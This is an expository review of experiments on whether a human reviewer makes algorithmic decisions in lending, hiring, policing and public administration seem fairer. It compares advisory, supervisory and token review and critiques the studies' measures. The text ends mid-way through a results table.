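# How human review affects the perceived fairness of automated decisions

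## What human review is, and how perceived fairness is measured

Human review is any arrangement in which a person makes, checks or can override a decision that an algorithm helps to produce. Banks use algorithms to judge loan applications, employers to sort candidates, welfare agencies to flag claims and police forces to plan patrols. Many of them keep a person involved, in some cases because the law gives those affected a right to human intervention. The person is there to catch mistakes, but organisations and lawmakers also hope that people will find a decision fairer, and accept it more readily, if they know a person was involved. For about a decade, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists have tested whether this happens, mostly by describing decisions to people and asking for ratings. Their results conflict, partly because "human review" covers very different jobs and "fair"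 covers several different questions.

### One loan, six arrangements

Suppose that a woman applies to her bank for a loan, the bank's algorithm turns her down, and she gets a letter of refusal. No person took part. The bank could have handled the same application in five other ways:

- A loan officer reads the file and decides alone, without any algorithm.
- The algorithm recommends a refusal, and an officer who has both the file and the recommendation decides. This is an advisory arrangement: a person decides every case.
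- The algorithm screens out the weakest applications and an officer decides among those left. If the algorithm screens the woman out, no person ever sees her file, though the bank can tell its customers, more or less truthfully, that its officers make the lending decisions.
- The algorithm decides, and an officer approves its decisions, checks a sample of them or holds a veto. This is a supervisory arrangement.
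- The algorithm decides, and an officer looks at the case again if the woman asks.

Researchers call a decision involving both an algorithm and a person a combined or hybrid decision, and they classify the degrees of human involvement in different ways. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared four procedures: full human discretion, machine predictions with high human involvement, machine predictions with low human involvement, and full automation. Review on request is hard to place on this scale because it is started by the applicant rather than the bank. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and Balayn, 2023) accordingly treats human oversight and contestability (the chance to challenge a result) as separate influences.

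These labels don't show how much work the officer does. An officer with a veto may read every file or may approve four hundred refusals in a morning. Review is called token review when the officer has a formal role but rarely examines the case or changes the result. Automation bias, the tendency of a person checking a machine to follow it even when it is wrong, can lead to token review even when the officer means to check properly. An advisory arrangement can therefore become token review without anyone at the bank planning it.

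The woman with the letter can rarely tell which of these happened. Participants in most of the research are in a similar position. They read a vignette, a short description of a case whose details the researchers vary at random, and learn about the reviewer from only a sentence or two.

### What the questionnaires ask

Perceived fairness is how fair people say a decision or procedure is. A lending model's ratings may not match its results on statistical tests of equal treatment. The crudest measure is a single question, such as "how fair did you perceive the decision?", answered on a five- or seven-point scale. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies and found seven that relied on a single question. Another sixteen adapted scales that earlier researchers had written for human decision-makers. No study used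 a scale validated for algorithms, because none existed.

Procedural fairness is narrower and refers to the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the fairness of its result. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, for example, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) asked people how far they agreed that "this company's process for deciding which employees receive bonuses was fair". But their four-item measure also includes "the outcome of this decision was fair", and they treat the four items as one score. This is common enough that a paper about procedural fairness may report a number that is partly about results.

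Trust concerns what people expect of the decision-maker. For the loan, an item might read "I trust this bank to judge applications properly". Acceptance concerns what people would do or tolerate, as in "I would accept this decision without appealing against it". In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) criticise researchers for using such terms interchangeably when they mean different things. The word "trust" appeared more than a hundred times per paper on average, but only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. Biały and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use AI. This definition suits chatbots better than loan decisions, because a loan applicant doesn't use the bank's algorithm.

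A study can shift one of these measures without changing the others. The applicant may think the procedure fairer because an officer read her file, but still think the refusal wrong. She may also accept a refusal she finds unfair, because an appeal would take two afternoons. Among the studies that Starke and colleagues collected, A. J. Wang (2018) found that people considered human decisions in criminal justice fairer than algorithmic ones, but were more willing to accept a discriminatory outcome from an algorithm. Shin and co-workers reported in several papers that perceived fairness raises trust in an algorithm's recommendations, whereas Kasinidou and co-workers (2021) found no correlation between the two in a study of loan decisions.

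The result of a decision also affects how fair people think it is. In the first experiment by Newman and colleagues, participants rated promotions 0.63 points fairer than layoffs on a seven-point scale, close to the 0.71-point gap between managers and an algorithm. So when a reviewer upholds a loan denial, the denial still lowers the applicant's rating, and studies that never mention a result may overstate how much the reviewer adds.

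### Who gives the rating

The woman who wanted the loan is the decision subject, and someone who reads about her in a newspaper or a vignette is an observer. The difference might matter a good deal, because an observer loses nothing when the bank refuses the loan and may care more about whether the bank's policy is sound in general.

In *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge an evaluation differently as recipients than as observers. They asked 403 Americans to imagine a performance report at an investment bank, written by either an algorithm or a human manager, and addressed either to the participant or to an employee named Jason. Participants rated how respectful the treatment was on a five-point scale. Those who imagined receiving the report gave the algorithm 2.73 and the manager 3.71, while those who read about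 Jason gave 2.44 and 3.36. Observers rated both evaluators slightly lower, but the gap between human and algorithm was nearly the same. This gives some support to studies that use observers, although the recipients had only imagined their role and the report did not affect anyone's pay.

People who are closer to having a real stake in a decision seem to react less strongly. In one study by Newman and colleagues, 1,654 employees of a large private university read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay, knowing that changes to personnel practice were coming. They rated a human resources algorithm 3.35 out of seven and a human resources team 3.52. The difference is statistically significant but only about a quarter of the size Newman and colleagues had found with online workers judging an unnamed company. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the employees' stake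 may not explain the smaller difference.

The comparison should exclude a third group, the people who work with algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) showed that forecasters become much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output by even a few per cent. Newman and colleagues point out that such an adjustment does not necessarily satisfy the people the forecast is about, because it gives control only to the forecaster.

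### Why a reviewer might matter

Most theories of procedural fairness predate algorithmic decision-making. The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied courtrooms in the 1970s. The handbook chapter *Organizational Justice* reports that they found disputants considered a procedure fair when they had process control, meaning they could voice their concerns to try to influence the outcome. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes how Thibaut and Walker later classified procedures as inquisitorial if a central decision-maker controls the evidence and adversarial if the parties do. An automated loan refusal is about as inquisitorial as a procedure can get, because the bank picks the data and the applicant has nobody to address.

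On this account, a reviewer helps if the person affected by the decision can put her case to him and he can act on it. An officer who silently rereads the file, however carefully, gives her little control. Consistent with this, Starke and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found an algorithm's division of resources fairer when they could adjust it themselves. A token reviewer doesn't help once she knows that nothing she says will influence him.

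Gerald Leventhal argued in 1980 that allocation procedures seem fair when they are consistent, suppress bias, use accurate information, allow correction and meet ethical standards. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), which applies his rules to algorithms, also lists representativeness. A human reviewer makes correction possible, but may well make decisions less consistent and may bring prejudices that the algorithm lacks. The rules therefore do not imply that adding a person always helps. They do imply that a reviewer who never changes a result corrects nothing and so deserves no credit for fairness.

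Newman and colleagues build on one of Leventhal's rules, accuracy. They argue that people think an algorithm considers only what it can count and misses how the pieces fit together, and so conclude that it decides on poor information. They call this reductionism. In their first experiment, 199 online workers read that a company was promoting or laying off half its staff, and that either its managers or an algorithm had picked the names. Participants thought the algorithm considered more factors than the managers did (about 7.5 against 6), but rated it less fair (4.21 against 4.92). The statistical analysis linked the lower rating to a belief that the algorithm neglected qualities such as leadership and attitude. The university employees rated a process fairer when told it considered leadership and potential rather than hours and profitability, but they rated the algorithm less fair than the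 human team in both cases.

Newman and colleagues came closest to testing human review in another experiment, in which 189 people each received one of four accounts of how a company set its annual bonuses: an algorithm set them alone; an algorithm set them and the human resources team could then adjust them by up to 10%; the team set them and could consider an algorithm's recommendation; or the team set them alone. The researchers predicted that perceived fairness would depend on whether the algorithm or the team led the process, and they concluded that people still see an algorithmic process as unfair when humans can make small adjustments.

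Their statistics support a weaker conclusion. The two versions led by an algorithm, combined, scored below the two led by people, and the algorithm alone scored below the other three combined. They report no direct comparison between the 10% adjustment and the algorithm alone, and with fewer than fifty people per version on average, such a test would have had little power. Starke and colleagues read the same experiment as evidence that human oversight raised perceived fairness, though not to the level of a purely human decision. The vignette also left out whether the team ever used its 10%, so participants had to guess whether the review was real or token.

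All three accounts so far value the reviewer for their effect on the decision. In Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's group-value model, by contrast, people read a procedure as a sign of their standing with the group or institution that runs it, so attentive and polite treatment matters for its own sake, even if the result stays the same. The best evidence that algorithms do badly at this comes from Chun and colleagues, who surveyed people who had recently had a job interview, 98 with an AI interviewer and 99 with a human over Zoom. The AI group rated their interview 3.91 out of five for respectful treatment, and the human group rated theirs 4.61. Ratings of freedom from bias differed too, but less. Pooling four studies, they estimated the loss in perceived respect at 0.75 and the loss in perceived freedom from bias at 0.35.

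In one of the four studies, the human evaluator was a senior vice-president rather than the participant's own supervisor, and participants still rated the human higher on respect. This matters for review because a bank's reviewer will usually be a stranger. Chun and colleagues attributed part of the gap to individualised consideration, measured with items such as "The evaluation appropriately considers my individual characteristics". Newman and colleagues measured something similar, but they concluded that a decision that ignores the individual rests on bad information, whereas Chun and colleagues see it as an insult. I would not rely heavily on the distinction between respect and bias in that last study, because the two ratings correlated at 0.81.

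 None of the four studies tested a combined decision either, so what they say about reviewers is indirect.

On the standing account, even a small human role may affect how fair a decision seems. A short conversation with an officer who cannot change the refusal could still show the applicant that the bank takes her seriously. Chun and colleagues similarly suggest that firms let people meet a human evaluator at the start or the end of the process. But an applicant who discovers that the officer never opened her file may feel more slighted than if the bank had admitted to using a machine.

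A reviewer also gives the person affected by a decision someone who must answer for it. Theorists have developed this reason less fully than the others. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* (2024) identified four themes in participants' own explanations of their ratings. One was "the human aspect of decision-making", and accountability may be part of what people mean by it. If accountability is what matters, an officer's name on the letter could make the decision seem fairer even when the officer did little, provided that he bears the consequences. He may then become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, an operator who takes the blame for a failure he barely controlled.

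All of these accounts predict that the officer's presence will make the decision seem fairer as long as the applicant believes he examined her case, so a study that only mentions a reviewer cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ once people learn how little the officer does. The benefit should then disappear if people want errors corrected, but some of it could remain if they want recognition or a person to hold responsible.

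### Mixed results for humans against algorithms

People often don't find algorithms less fair than humans to begin with, although all of this assumes that they do. Fourteen of the 39 studies in the review by Starke and colleagues compared human with algorithmic decisions, and their results were mixed. When Helberger and colleagues (2020) asked who would make the fairer decision, 54% of respondents chose AI and 33% chose a human. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students thought algorithmic university admissions were fairer in both procedure and result. Most studies of hiring, criminal justice and the division of shared tasks found that people thought human decisions were fairer, and two studies found no significant difference.

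Some of the disagreement comes from the task. Lee (2018) found no difference in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions when the work seemed mechanical, but people rated human decisions fairer when the work seemed to need human judgement. Nagtegaal (2021) found that people preferred algorithms for simple decisions and humans for complex ones. But Araujo et al. (2020) found that people rated algorithms above humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice, which does not fit well with a general preference for human judgement when the stakes are high. Perceived fairness also depends on who would otherwise make the decision. In an American experiment on policing, Miller and Keiser (2020) found that black respondents rated automated decisions fairer than human ones, but only when they felt that their group lacked representation among the human decision-makers.

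Results depend partly on what the questionnaire asks. In a single experiment, Kaibel and co-workers (2019) found that people rated algorithms higher on consistency and humans higher on personableness. A researcher who had asked about only one of these would have reported a clear advantage for either algorithms or humans.

Findings within business are more consistent. In a meta-analysis, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2023) combined 67 effect sizes from 21 studies with 7,818 participants and found that people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. Reductionism should make algorithms seem less fair in hiring and promotion in particular, whereas a loan may be closer to the simple, easily quantified decisions for which Nagtegaal's respondents preferred the algorithm.

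Only a few of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed in 2021 looked at decisions made by humans and algorithms together. Nagtegaal found that people considered these decisions the fairest for complex tasks, while Newman and colleagues found that people considered them less fair than purely human decisions. R. Wang and colleagues (2020) varied how much people took part in building and running an algorithm and found no significant effect on perceived fairness. The 2022 version of the review covers 58 studies, still almost all from Western democracies.

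## Experiments comparing automated, human and combined decisions

People may prefer a police officer's decision to an algorithm's and still see no improvement when an officer checks the algorithm's work. Most experiments cannot show this because they compare only human decisions with fully automated ones. In *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2021), for example, participants read about a police decision made by either an officer or an algorithm. They thought the algorithm's decision was less fair and less appropriate, but nobody read about an officer who used an algorithm. To measure what a person adds, researchers need to compare two descriptions of the same automated process, one with a person involved and one without. Only a handful of experiments do this. In two of them, adding a person made no detectable difference, and in two others it helped a good deal.

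### A qualification test and a refused loan

In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, that the site was testing a new algorithm. The algorithm would decide who earned the Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers submitted their identification numbers so that the algorithm could check their records, and then learned that they had passed or failed. The researchers had drawn the results at random, and told the workers so afterwards. Until then, the 579 American workers in the analysis had reason to think that the decision was real and affected them, which is rare in this research.

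The study described the human role in a single sentence. Some workers read that staff then considered the algorithm's decision "on a case-by-case basis", and the rest read that the algorithm made the final decision. Wang and colleagues averaged six ratings into a fairness score from one to seven. Reading about staff review raised the score by 0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.113, so the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 0.13 points to a gain of about 0.31. By comparison, failing the test lowered the score by 1.04 points, and reading that the algorithm made many more errors for some demographic groups than for others lowered it by 0.40.

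Wang and colleagues suspect that their descriptions made too little impression. The sentence about staff competed for attention with sentences about who had built the algorithm, what kind of model it used and how much the company published about it, and with a table of error rates. Workers had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing, so most had probably read it properly, though they may have forgotten or disbelieved parts of it by the time they gave their ratings. The average may also hide a disagreement, since opposing views would cancel out if both were common. One worker wanted "some human oversight to increase its fairness", while another thought the process somewhat fair "because there is no human error from an Amazon employee".

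The effect of staff involvement may also have depended on the test result. Staff involvement was associated with slightly higher ratings among workers who passed and slightly lower ratings among those who failed. The difference between these two effects, 0.42 points with a standard error of 0.221, falls just short of statistical significance and is one of ten interactions in the same model, so it may well be due to chance. If it is real, perhaps a refusal feels worse when a person has looked at the record and agreed with the decision.

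In the 2023 experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, 267 participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific judged a decision about someone else. They read that a bank had refused a customer called Kim a loan for either a house or a holiday. About half read that the process was fully automated. The others read that the bank's artificial intelligence system decided every application on which it had high confidence, but that when its confidence was low, "a human oversees the decision and makes the final verdict". The researchers also varied whether Kim received an explanation and whether Kim could appeal.

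Oversight left the average rating of procedural fairness almost unchanged (p = 0.95). A significance test cannot show that there is no effect, so Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were 7.43 times as likely if oversight had no effect as under the alternative, which statisticians conventionally call moderate evidence. The stakes did not change this result, although participants did see the home loan as more serious.

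The other two safeguards raised fairness ratings. Explanations accounted for about 22% of the variation in ratings of informational fairness, meaning how fairly the bank had kept Kim informed, once the researchers had set aside the other factors. The chance to appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of procedural fairness on the same basis. Having a human reviewer hear the appeal instead of the same AI system made no clear difference.

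However, the fairness scales were somewhat better suited to detecting the effects of appeals and explanations than those of human oversight. One of the seven items on the procedural fairness scale is more or less directly about whether Kim could appeal, and appeals affected that item far more than any other. The informational scale likewise covers whether the information was thorough and understandable, which is close to measuring whether there was an explanation. Neither scale has an item on whether anybody looked at Kim's file. The nearest items concern consistency and freedom from bias. Oversight lowered the ratings on those items, as Leventhal's rules would suggest, but Yurrita and colleagues describe the drop as slight and had not planned the item-by-item tests in advance.

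A more serious problem is that participants never learned whether Kim's application was one of the low-confidence cases. They read about the bank's general procedure and then about a refusal emailed a few hours later. A careful reader could conclude that no human had seen the file, so that even under the process with oversight, the decision on Kim's application was automated. The comments fit this reading. Seventy-five participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read about the process with oversight, and thirteen wanted a person to make the final decision every time. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people sort decision-makers into "a human" and "not a human", and put a process in which the AI judges first in the second category. Forty-seven participants also saw a drawback to adding people, mentioning that the process was quick without them.

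### Officials who decide on a recommendation

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022), gave the person a bigger role in the decision. In July 2021, 3,930 members of the German Internet Panel, a standing survey that recruits from random samples of the population aged 16 to 75, each rated the fairness of four decisions: one by a bank, one by an employer, one about early release from prison and one by an employment agency. Kern and colleagues varied who decided, whether the program used data from the internet, and whether the decision offered people something or took something away.

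In the employment agency case, for example, a program holds data about a job seeker who might receive a support measure. The three versions differed as follows:

- The program compares the job seeker with people who have completed the measure successfully, and determines automatically whether the job seeker gets it.
- The program makes the same comparison and gives an employee a recommendation. The employee makes the final decision.
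- The employee makes the comparison, using the program's data, and decides.

Even the version with the most human involvement uses a computer, so the experiment has no purely human decision to compare against. After each case, respondents answered "How fair do you find it is to make a decision in this way?" on a four-point scale from "not at all fair" to "very fair".

Respondents thought that an employee who received the program's recommendation was fairer than the program alone, and about as fair as an employee who did the comparison without one. The size of the difference depended on the setting. For banks, respondents thought the version with a recommendation was fairer than even the mainly human one. In the other three settings, they put more weight on the human part, and they rated full automation especially low for decisions on jobs and prison release. Older respondents were relatively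 favourable to recommendations in the job cases, but otherwise age and gender made little difference to people's preferences.

A combined decision could still seem unfair. Across all the cases, respondents chose the lower two points of the scale more often than the upper two, and ratings in the job and prison cases started from a low level. Respondents rated fairness and acceptability in separate questions, but their answers were strongly correlated (a rank correlation of 0.907). Kern and colleagues think both questions may have measured a general sense of whether the use of the system was "okay". The gain from a human decider may therefore reflect greater general approval, and not necessarily a judgment about the procedure itself.

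*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a second clear gain, in a case based on a system that Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing people who let out property, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 223 Prolific users in richer countries. Participants read that a city was introducing AI to follow up reports of illegal rentals, and the researchers asked them to take the viewpoint of somebody subject to the decision. In the automated version, the AI assessed the property and its output alone determined whether the owner got a warning letter. In the combined version, the AI only screened properties, and a civil servant assessed its output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send a first warning. Participants also saw a diagram of the process and a worked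 example, so they knew more about the civil servant than the Mechanical Turk workers knew about the staff.

Before asking about fairness, Yurrita and colleagues asked what participants thought of the decision-maker, whether that was the AI alone or the AI together with the civil servant. They used a model from research on trust in organisations, which has three parts:

- *Ability* is having the skills for the task.
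- *Benevolence* is goodwill towards the person affected.
- *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the person affected finds acceptable.

Adding the civil servant raised ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity. Eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with the difference between the two versions, was 0.32 for ability, 0.18 for benevolence and 0.24 for integrity. The researchers had not planned the integrity test. The type of model and the source of its data, which they also varied, had no significant effect of their own on integrity ratings.

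On a scale from −3 to 3, the average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 for the AI alone to −0.49 with the civil servant, so participants found the city less uncaring but still did not credit it with goodwill. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people resent having no alternative to a public authority, or that participants thought a warning too harsh. The ratings need careful interpretation because the items come from a questionnaire about trust in managers, and some participants may have thought that a computer program cannot have goodwill, which alone would produce a gap between the two conditions.

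One question on a seven-point scale measured perceived fairness. Involving a civil servant raised the average rating by 1.25 points, a large effect that exceeded the drop in ratings from failing the test in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

### Why the civil servant helped

Yurrita and colleagues tried to explain the 1.25 points with a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into an indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct effect, which does not. For example, if the intermediate variable is perceived ability, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the effect of the civil servant on perceived ability and *b* is the change in fairness that goes with one more point of perceived ability among people who read the same version. The direct effect is *c* − *a* × *b*, where *c* is the total effect of the civil servant on fairness. The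 researchers estimated the precision of the indirect effect by recalculating it on 500 random resamples of their data.

The indirect effect was 1.40 points through perceived ability (95% interval 1.07 to 1.77) and 1.23 points through perceived integrity (95% interval 0.94 to 1.51). Each is about as large as the total effect of 1.25, so the researchers call the mediation complete, meaning that involving the civil servant had no further effect once they accounted for how able or how principled the decision-maker seemed.

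The two figures cannot be separate shares of the effect, because they add up to 2.63 points, more than twice the total. The researchers tested each variable separately, so if participants who thought the decision-maker able also tended to think it principled, both analyses counted much of the same effect. These figures therefore do not show how much of the gain came from ability and how much from integrity.

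In a regression that included all three ratings, one more point of ability went with 0.42 more points of fairness and one more point of integrity with 0.63, while benevolence had no significant relation to fairness. People may therefore want a reviewer mainly because they care about getting decisions right and following proper principles. If they mainly wanted a sign that the authority cared about them, as the group-value model might suggest, benevolence should have mattered most. This evidence is weak, however, because the three ratings rise and fall together, which makes it hard to separate their relations to fairness.

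A more fundamental limit applies to most mediation analyses in this field. The researchers randomly assigned which participants read about a civil servant, so the total effect is causal, but the link between perceived ability and fairness is a correlation because they did not randomise how able participants thought the decision-maker was. The influence could run the other way if participants first feel that the process is unfair and then rate the decision-maker as less able. Earlier work on human managers, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, found that judgements of fairness and trustworthiness influence each other. A stronger test would keep the civil servant in every version and vary his or her training or error rate.

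The order of the questions may have mattered too. Participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker and explained their answers in writing before they reached the single question about fairness. By then they had spent several minutes thinking about whether a computer can be competent, kind and principled. In the loan experiment, participants read the story and completed the fairness scales without answering such questions first.

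### Advisory and supervisory arrangements

Yurrita and colleagues found a clear benefit where earlier studies, including their own group's, had not. They suggest that this is partly because the questionnaires differed and partly because people in the earlier experiments mainly supervised the AI, whereas the civil servant in theirs made the decision with advice from the AI. They expect the same benefit in other uses of AI as long as the person's role is equally meaningful.

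They do not cite Kern and colleagues, whose results agree with theirs and can therefore serve as an independent check. The German employees also decided every case based on a program's recommendation, and people also thought this fairer than full automation. Newman and colleagues' bonus experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly.

| Experiment | What the person does | Participants | Effect of adding the person |
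|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, work qualification | Staff consider the algorithm's decision case by case | 579 US online workers | 0.09 points out of seven, not significant |
| Yurrita and colleagues, loans | A person decides when the AI has low confidence | 267 Prolific users | No detectable effect on procedural fairness |
| Kern and colleagues, four settings | An employee gets a recommendation and decides | 3,930 German panel members | Fairer than full automation |
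| Yurrita and colleagues, holiday rentals | A civil servant assesses the AI's output and decides | 223 Prolific users | 1.25 points on a seven-point scale |

The pattern is less clear than it looks in the table, mainly because of the Mechanical Turk experiment, which Yurrita and colleagues count as supervisory. The staff considered every case, so workers could easily have thought the staff made the decision. The text called the result "the algorithm's decision" but did not specify who had the final say. Workers could have worked this out by comparing it with the other version, in which the algorithm made the final decision, but each worker read only one version. If the arrangement was advisory, it is a clear exception to the pattern. If it was supervisory, checking every case is not enough to make a process seem fairer, and a person has to make the final decision.

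Nagtegaal's 2021 experiments with public employees are even harder to classify. Yurrita and colleagues describe the arrangement as advisory in one passage of the rentals paper, but elsewhere list the experiments among studies that mainly gave people a supervisory role. They summarise the results as showing that a combined decision could raise perceived procedural fairness for simple tasks, but that for complex tasks employees preferred it to a purely human decision only when they could compare the two side by side. Kern and colleagues summarise the same work as evidence that adding an algorithm to a human decision-maker may help. That does not establish whether adding a human to an algorithm helps.

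This leaves one clear case, the loan experiment, in which human supervision did not change perceived fairness, and two clear cases in which an advisory arrangement improved it. The experiments differ in many other ways, some of which could explain this contrast.

Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference in results. An experiment with 267 people can miss a small effect, but it should not miss one as large as the rentals effect. The largest gain consistent with the Mechanical Turk data is about 0.31 points, a quarter of the gain from the civil servant. Something about the scenarios or the questions must have changed the effect.

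The setting could explain part of the difference. Kern and colleagues found that Germans minded automation less in banking than in decisions on jobs or prison release, perhaps because people think lending is easier to standardise. If so, a study of loans is less likely to show a benefit from adding a human reviewer. The city's warning was also a penalty that the owner did not ask for, while Kim had applied for the loan and could try another bank. But the setting does not explain everything, because Kern and colleagues found that people preferred a human decider to full automation in banking too.

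The two results that seem most contradictory come from different measures of fairness. The null result for loans is on the seven-item procedural scale, whereas the gain for rentals is on a single question about overall fairness. Yurrita and colleagues also asked about overall fairness in the loan experiment, but they report only how it related to the other scales, not whether oversight changed it. An owner might think it fairer that a civil servant decides and still see no more opportunity to put his side of the case, which is part of what the procedural scale covers.

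Researchers often attribute null results to showing each participant only one version. People who see two versions side by side notice the difference, and Yurrita and colleagues think the lack of such a comparison may have weakened the effect of oversight in the loan experiment. Kern and colleagues' respondents could make some comparison, because each read four cases with the decision-maker drawn at random. Nearly all of them saw at least two of the three arrangements, though never for the same kind of decision. But the rentals experiment produced the large effect of 1.25 points with only one version per participant, so the design cannot fully explain the null results. Showing one version is better for studying the views of loan applicants, who normally deal with one bank and one procedure, while showing several is better for studying the views of voters, who compare a new policy with the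 alternatives.

People may simply ask who decided the particular case, which would explain most of these results without the labels "advisory" and "supervisory". In Kern and colleagues' experiment, it made little difference whether the employee or the program did the comparing, as long as the employee decided. In the rentals experiment, a civil servant also made the decision. In the loan experiment, the AI decided most cases and quite possibly Kim's, and in the Mechanical Turk experiment, the text described the decision as the algorithm's. This explanation also fits the suggestion that people sort decision-makers into human and not human. A proper test would use one case, keep the outcome and the questions the same, and vary only whether the person had the final word and had seen the file. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's comparison of high and low human involvement comes closer to this than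 any of the four experiments here.

If the idea is right, it is not entirely good news for advisory arrangements, which can turn into token review. Participants in the German and rentals experiments did not learn how often the official rejected the program's recommendations. They gave higher ratings because the official had formal authority, and perhaps because they assumed the official used it.

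### Reasons instead of a reviewer

Human review takes time and adds wage costs to every case, so organisations have an interest in cheaper ways to make automated decisions seem fair. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested one of these, giving people reasons for the decision. The 4,250 participants matched the German population on age, gender and education, and each read about three public decisions. One concerned an asylum seeker from Afghanistan who wanted to move from a reception centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, near his sister. Another concerned a mother looking for a bilingual daycare place within walking distance, and the third concerned a business psychology graduate applying for a master's programme in psychology.

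For a given participant, either officials or an automated system made the decisions, and the authority gave one of five kinds of reason:

- No reason, only the result.
- An empty statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations.
- The general criteria for such decisions, without applying them to the case.
- The criteria and a causal explanation of how they led to this result.
- The criteria and a counterfactual explanation of what would have had to be different for another result.

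For the woman who was refused a loan, a causal explanation might be that her income was too low for the sum she wanted. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have got the loan if her income had been 10% higher. Both are about her, whereas a list of the bank's criteria is the same for every customer.

Henning and Langenbach confirmed that people rated automated decisions less fair than human ones overall. Giving individualised reasons raised the ratings of both, compared with giving no reasons or general criteria. Ratings of automated decisions rose more, so the gap narrowed, and in some cases effectively closed, without a human reviewer.

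Findings by Newman and colleagues and by Chun and colleagues may explain why this works. Both groups found, in different ways, that people doubt whether an algorithm has taken account of the individual. A reviewer provides some assurance that somebody has. A letter that goes through the applicant's own circumstances may provide similar assurance, which would also explain why general criteria did less. Henning and Langenbach's own explanation is simpler. They expected individualised reasons to help mainly because they contain more information, whoever makes the decision.

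Other researchers have found that procedural changes can also improve how people see automated decisions, even when the automated decision-maker stays in place. Henning and Langenbach cite Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that a causal explanation can make an automated decision by a public authority seem more trustworthy, and Chen and co-workers (2022), who found that a right to a hearing can make automated decisions seem fairer.

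Henning and Langenbach compared an automated decision with reasons to a human decision with the same reasons, but they did not test an automated decision with a human reviewer. Kern and colleagues found that a combined decision could match a mainly human one in perceived fairness, but they did not vary the reasons. Giving reasons and adding a reviewer each brought automated decisions close to human ones, but in separate experiments with different benchmarks. These results therefore don't show that reasons improve perceived fairness as much as a reviewer does.

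Of these experiments, only the loan experiment tested both explanations and human oversight, and its results favour explanations, with some qualifications. Explanations strongly raised informational fairness, while oversight did not raise procedural fairness. But Yurrita and colleagues report an effect of explanations on only one of the seven procedural items, consistency. Each additional point of procedural fairness was associated with 0.87 more points of overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness, so explanations may improve a part of the judgement that counts for less. The two sets of explanations also differed. Kim's email listed the weight of ten factors and three ways in which the application would have succeeded, and 23 participants remarked that so much detail could be hard to understand.

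Real systems may not be able to give the kind of reasons that worked in the German study. Henning and Langenbach wrote stylised explanations so that they could attribute the same ones to officials and machines. They note that machine-learning models find correlations and are poorly suited to causal explanation, and that with some complex models it is practically impossible to say which inputs led to a result. Counterfactual explanations are easier to provide because they don't have to describe how the model works internally. An authority could also send a plausible letter that has little to do with how the system reached its decision, and recipients would find this as hard to detect as a token reviewer.

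Explanations also do not correct a mistake unless somebody can act on them. Lawyers often argue that explanations and appeals depend on each other, since applicants need to know why they were refused in order to challenge the decision. Yurrita and colleagues therefore expected the effect of a right to appeal to depend on whether Kim had received an explanation, but they found no sign of this. Participants valued the right to appeal just as much when Kim had received no explanation, and the data were about 13 times as likely if there was no interaction between the two safeguards.

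## Experiments varying how much the reviewer does

An official who decides on an algorithm's recommendation may study the file or approve the recommendation without checking it, and participants in most experiments have to guess which. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants how often the official checks the algorithm's work. In two of their four procedures an official has the final say, and the descriptions of these two differ only in how often he checks. The ratings therefore show whether people consider a procedure fairer when the review is real than when it is close to token.

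The participants were 1,598 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Each read about a single procedure in three public settings: police deciding whether to search everyone in a small area of a city for weapons, a school board deciding whether to admit an applicant, and an immigration authority deciding where a refugee should live. Each decision depends on an estimate of how likely something is, namely violent assaults in the area, the applicant's graduation or the refugee finding work. In the police setting, the four procedures were:

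- **Human alone.** A senior officer analyses past assaults, estimates the risk and decides whether to order searches.
- **High involvement.** An algorithm analyses the material and gives the officer its estimate. The text adds that "the police officer will always conduct his or her own analysis", and the officer decides on the basis of both.
- **Low involvement.** The algorithm does the same work, and the decision "will usually be based on the computer algorithm alone". The officer "will sometimes conduct his or her own analysis", and keeps full discretion.
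- **Machine alone.** The algorithm decides whether to order the searches, and the officer cannot override it.

Participants did not learn any of the decisions. They rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair), and then rated how accurate they expected the estimate to be, also out of seven.

| Procedure | Fairness, all settings | Police | School | Refugees | Expected accuracy |
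|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
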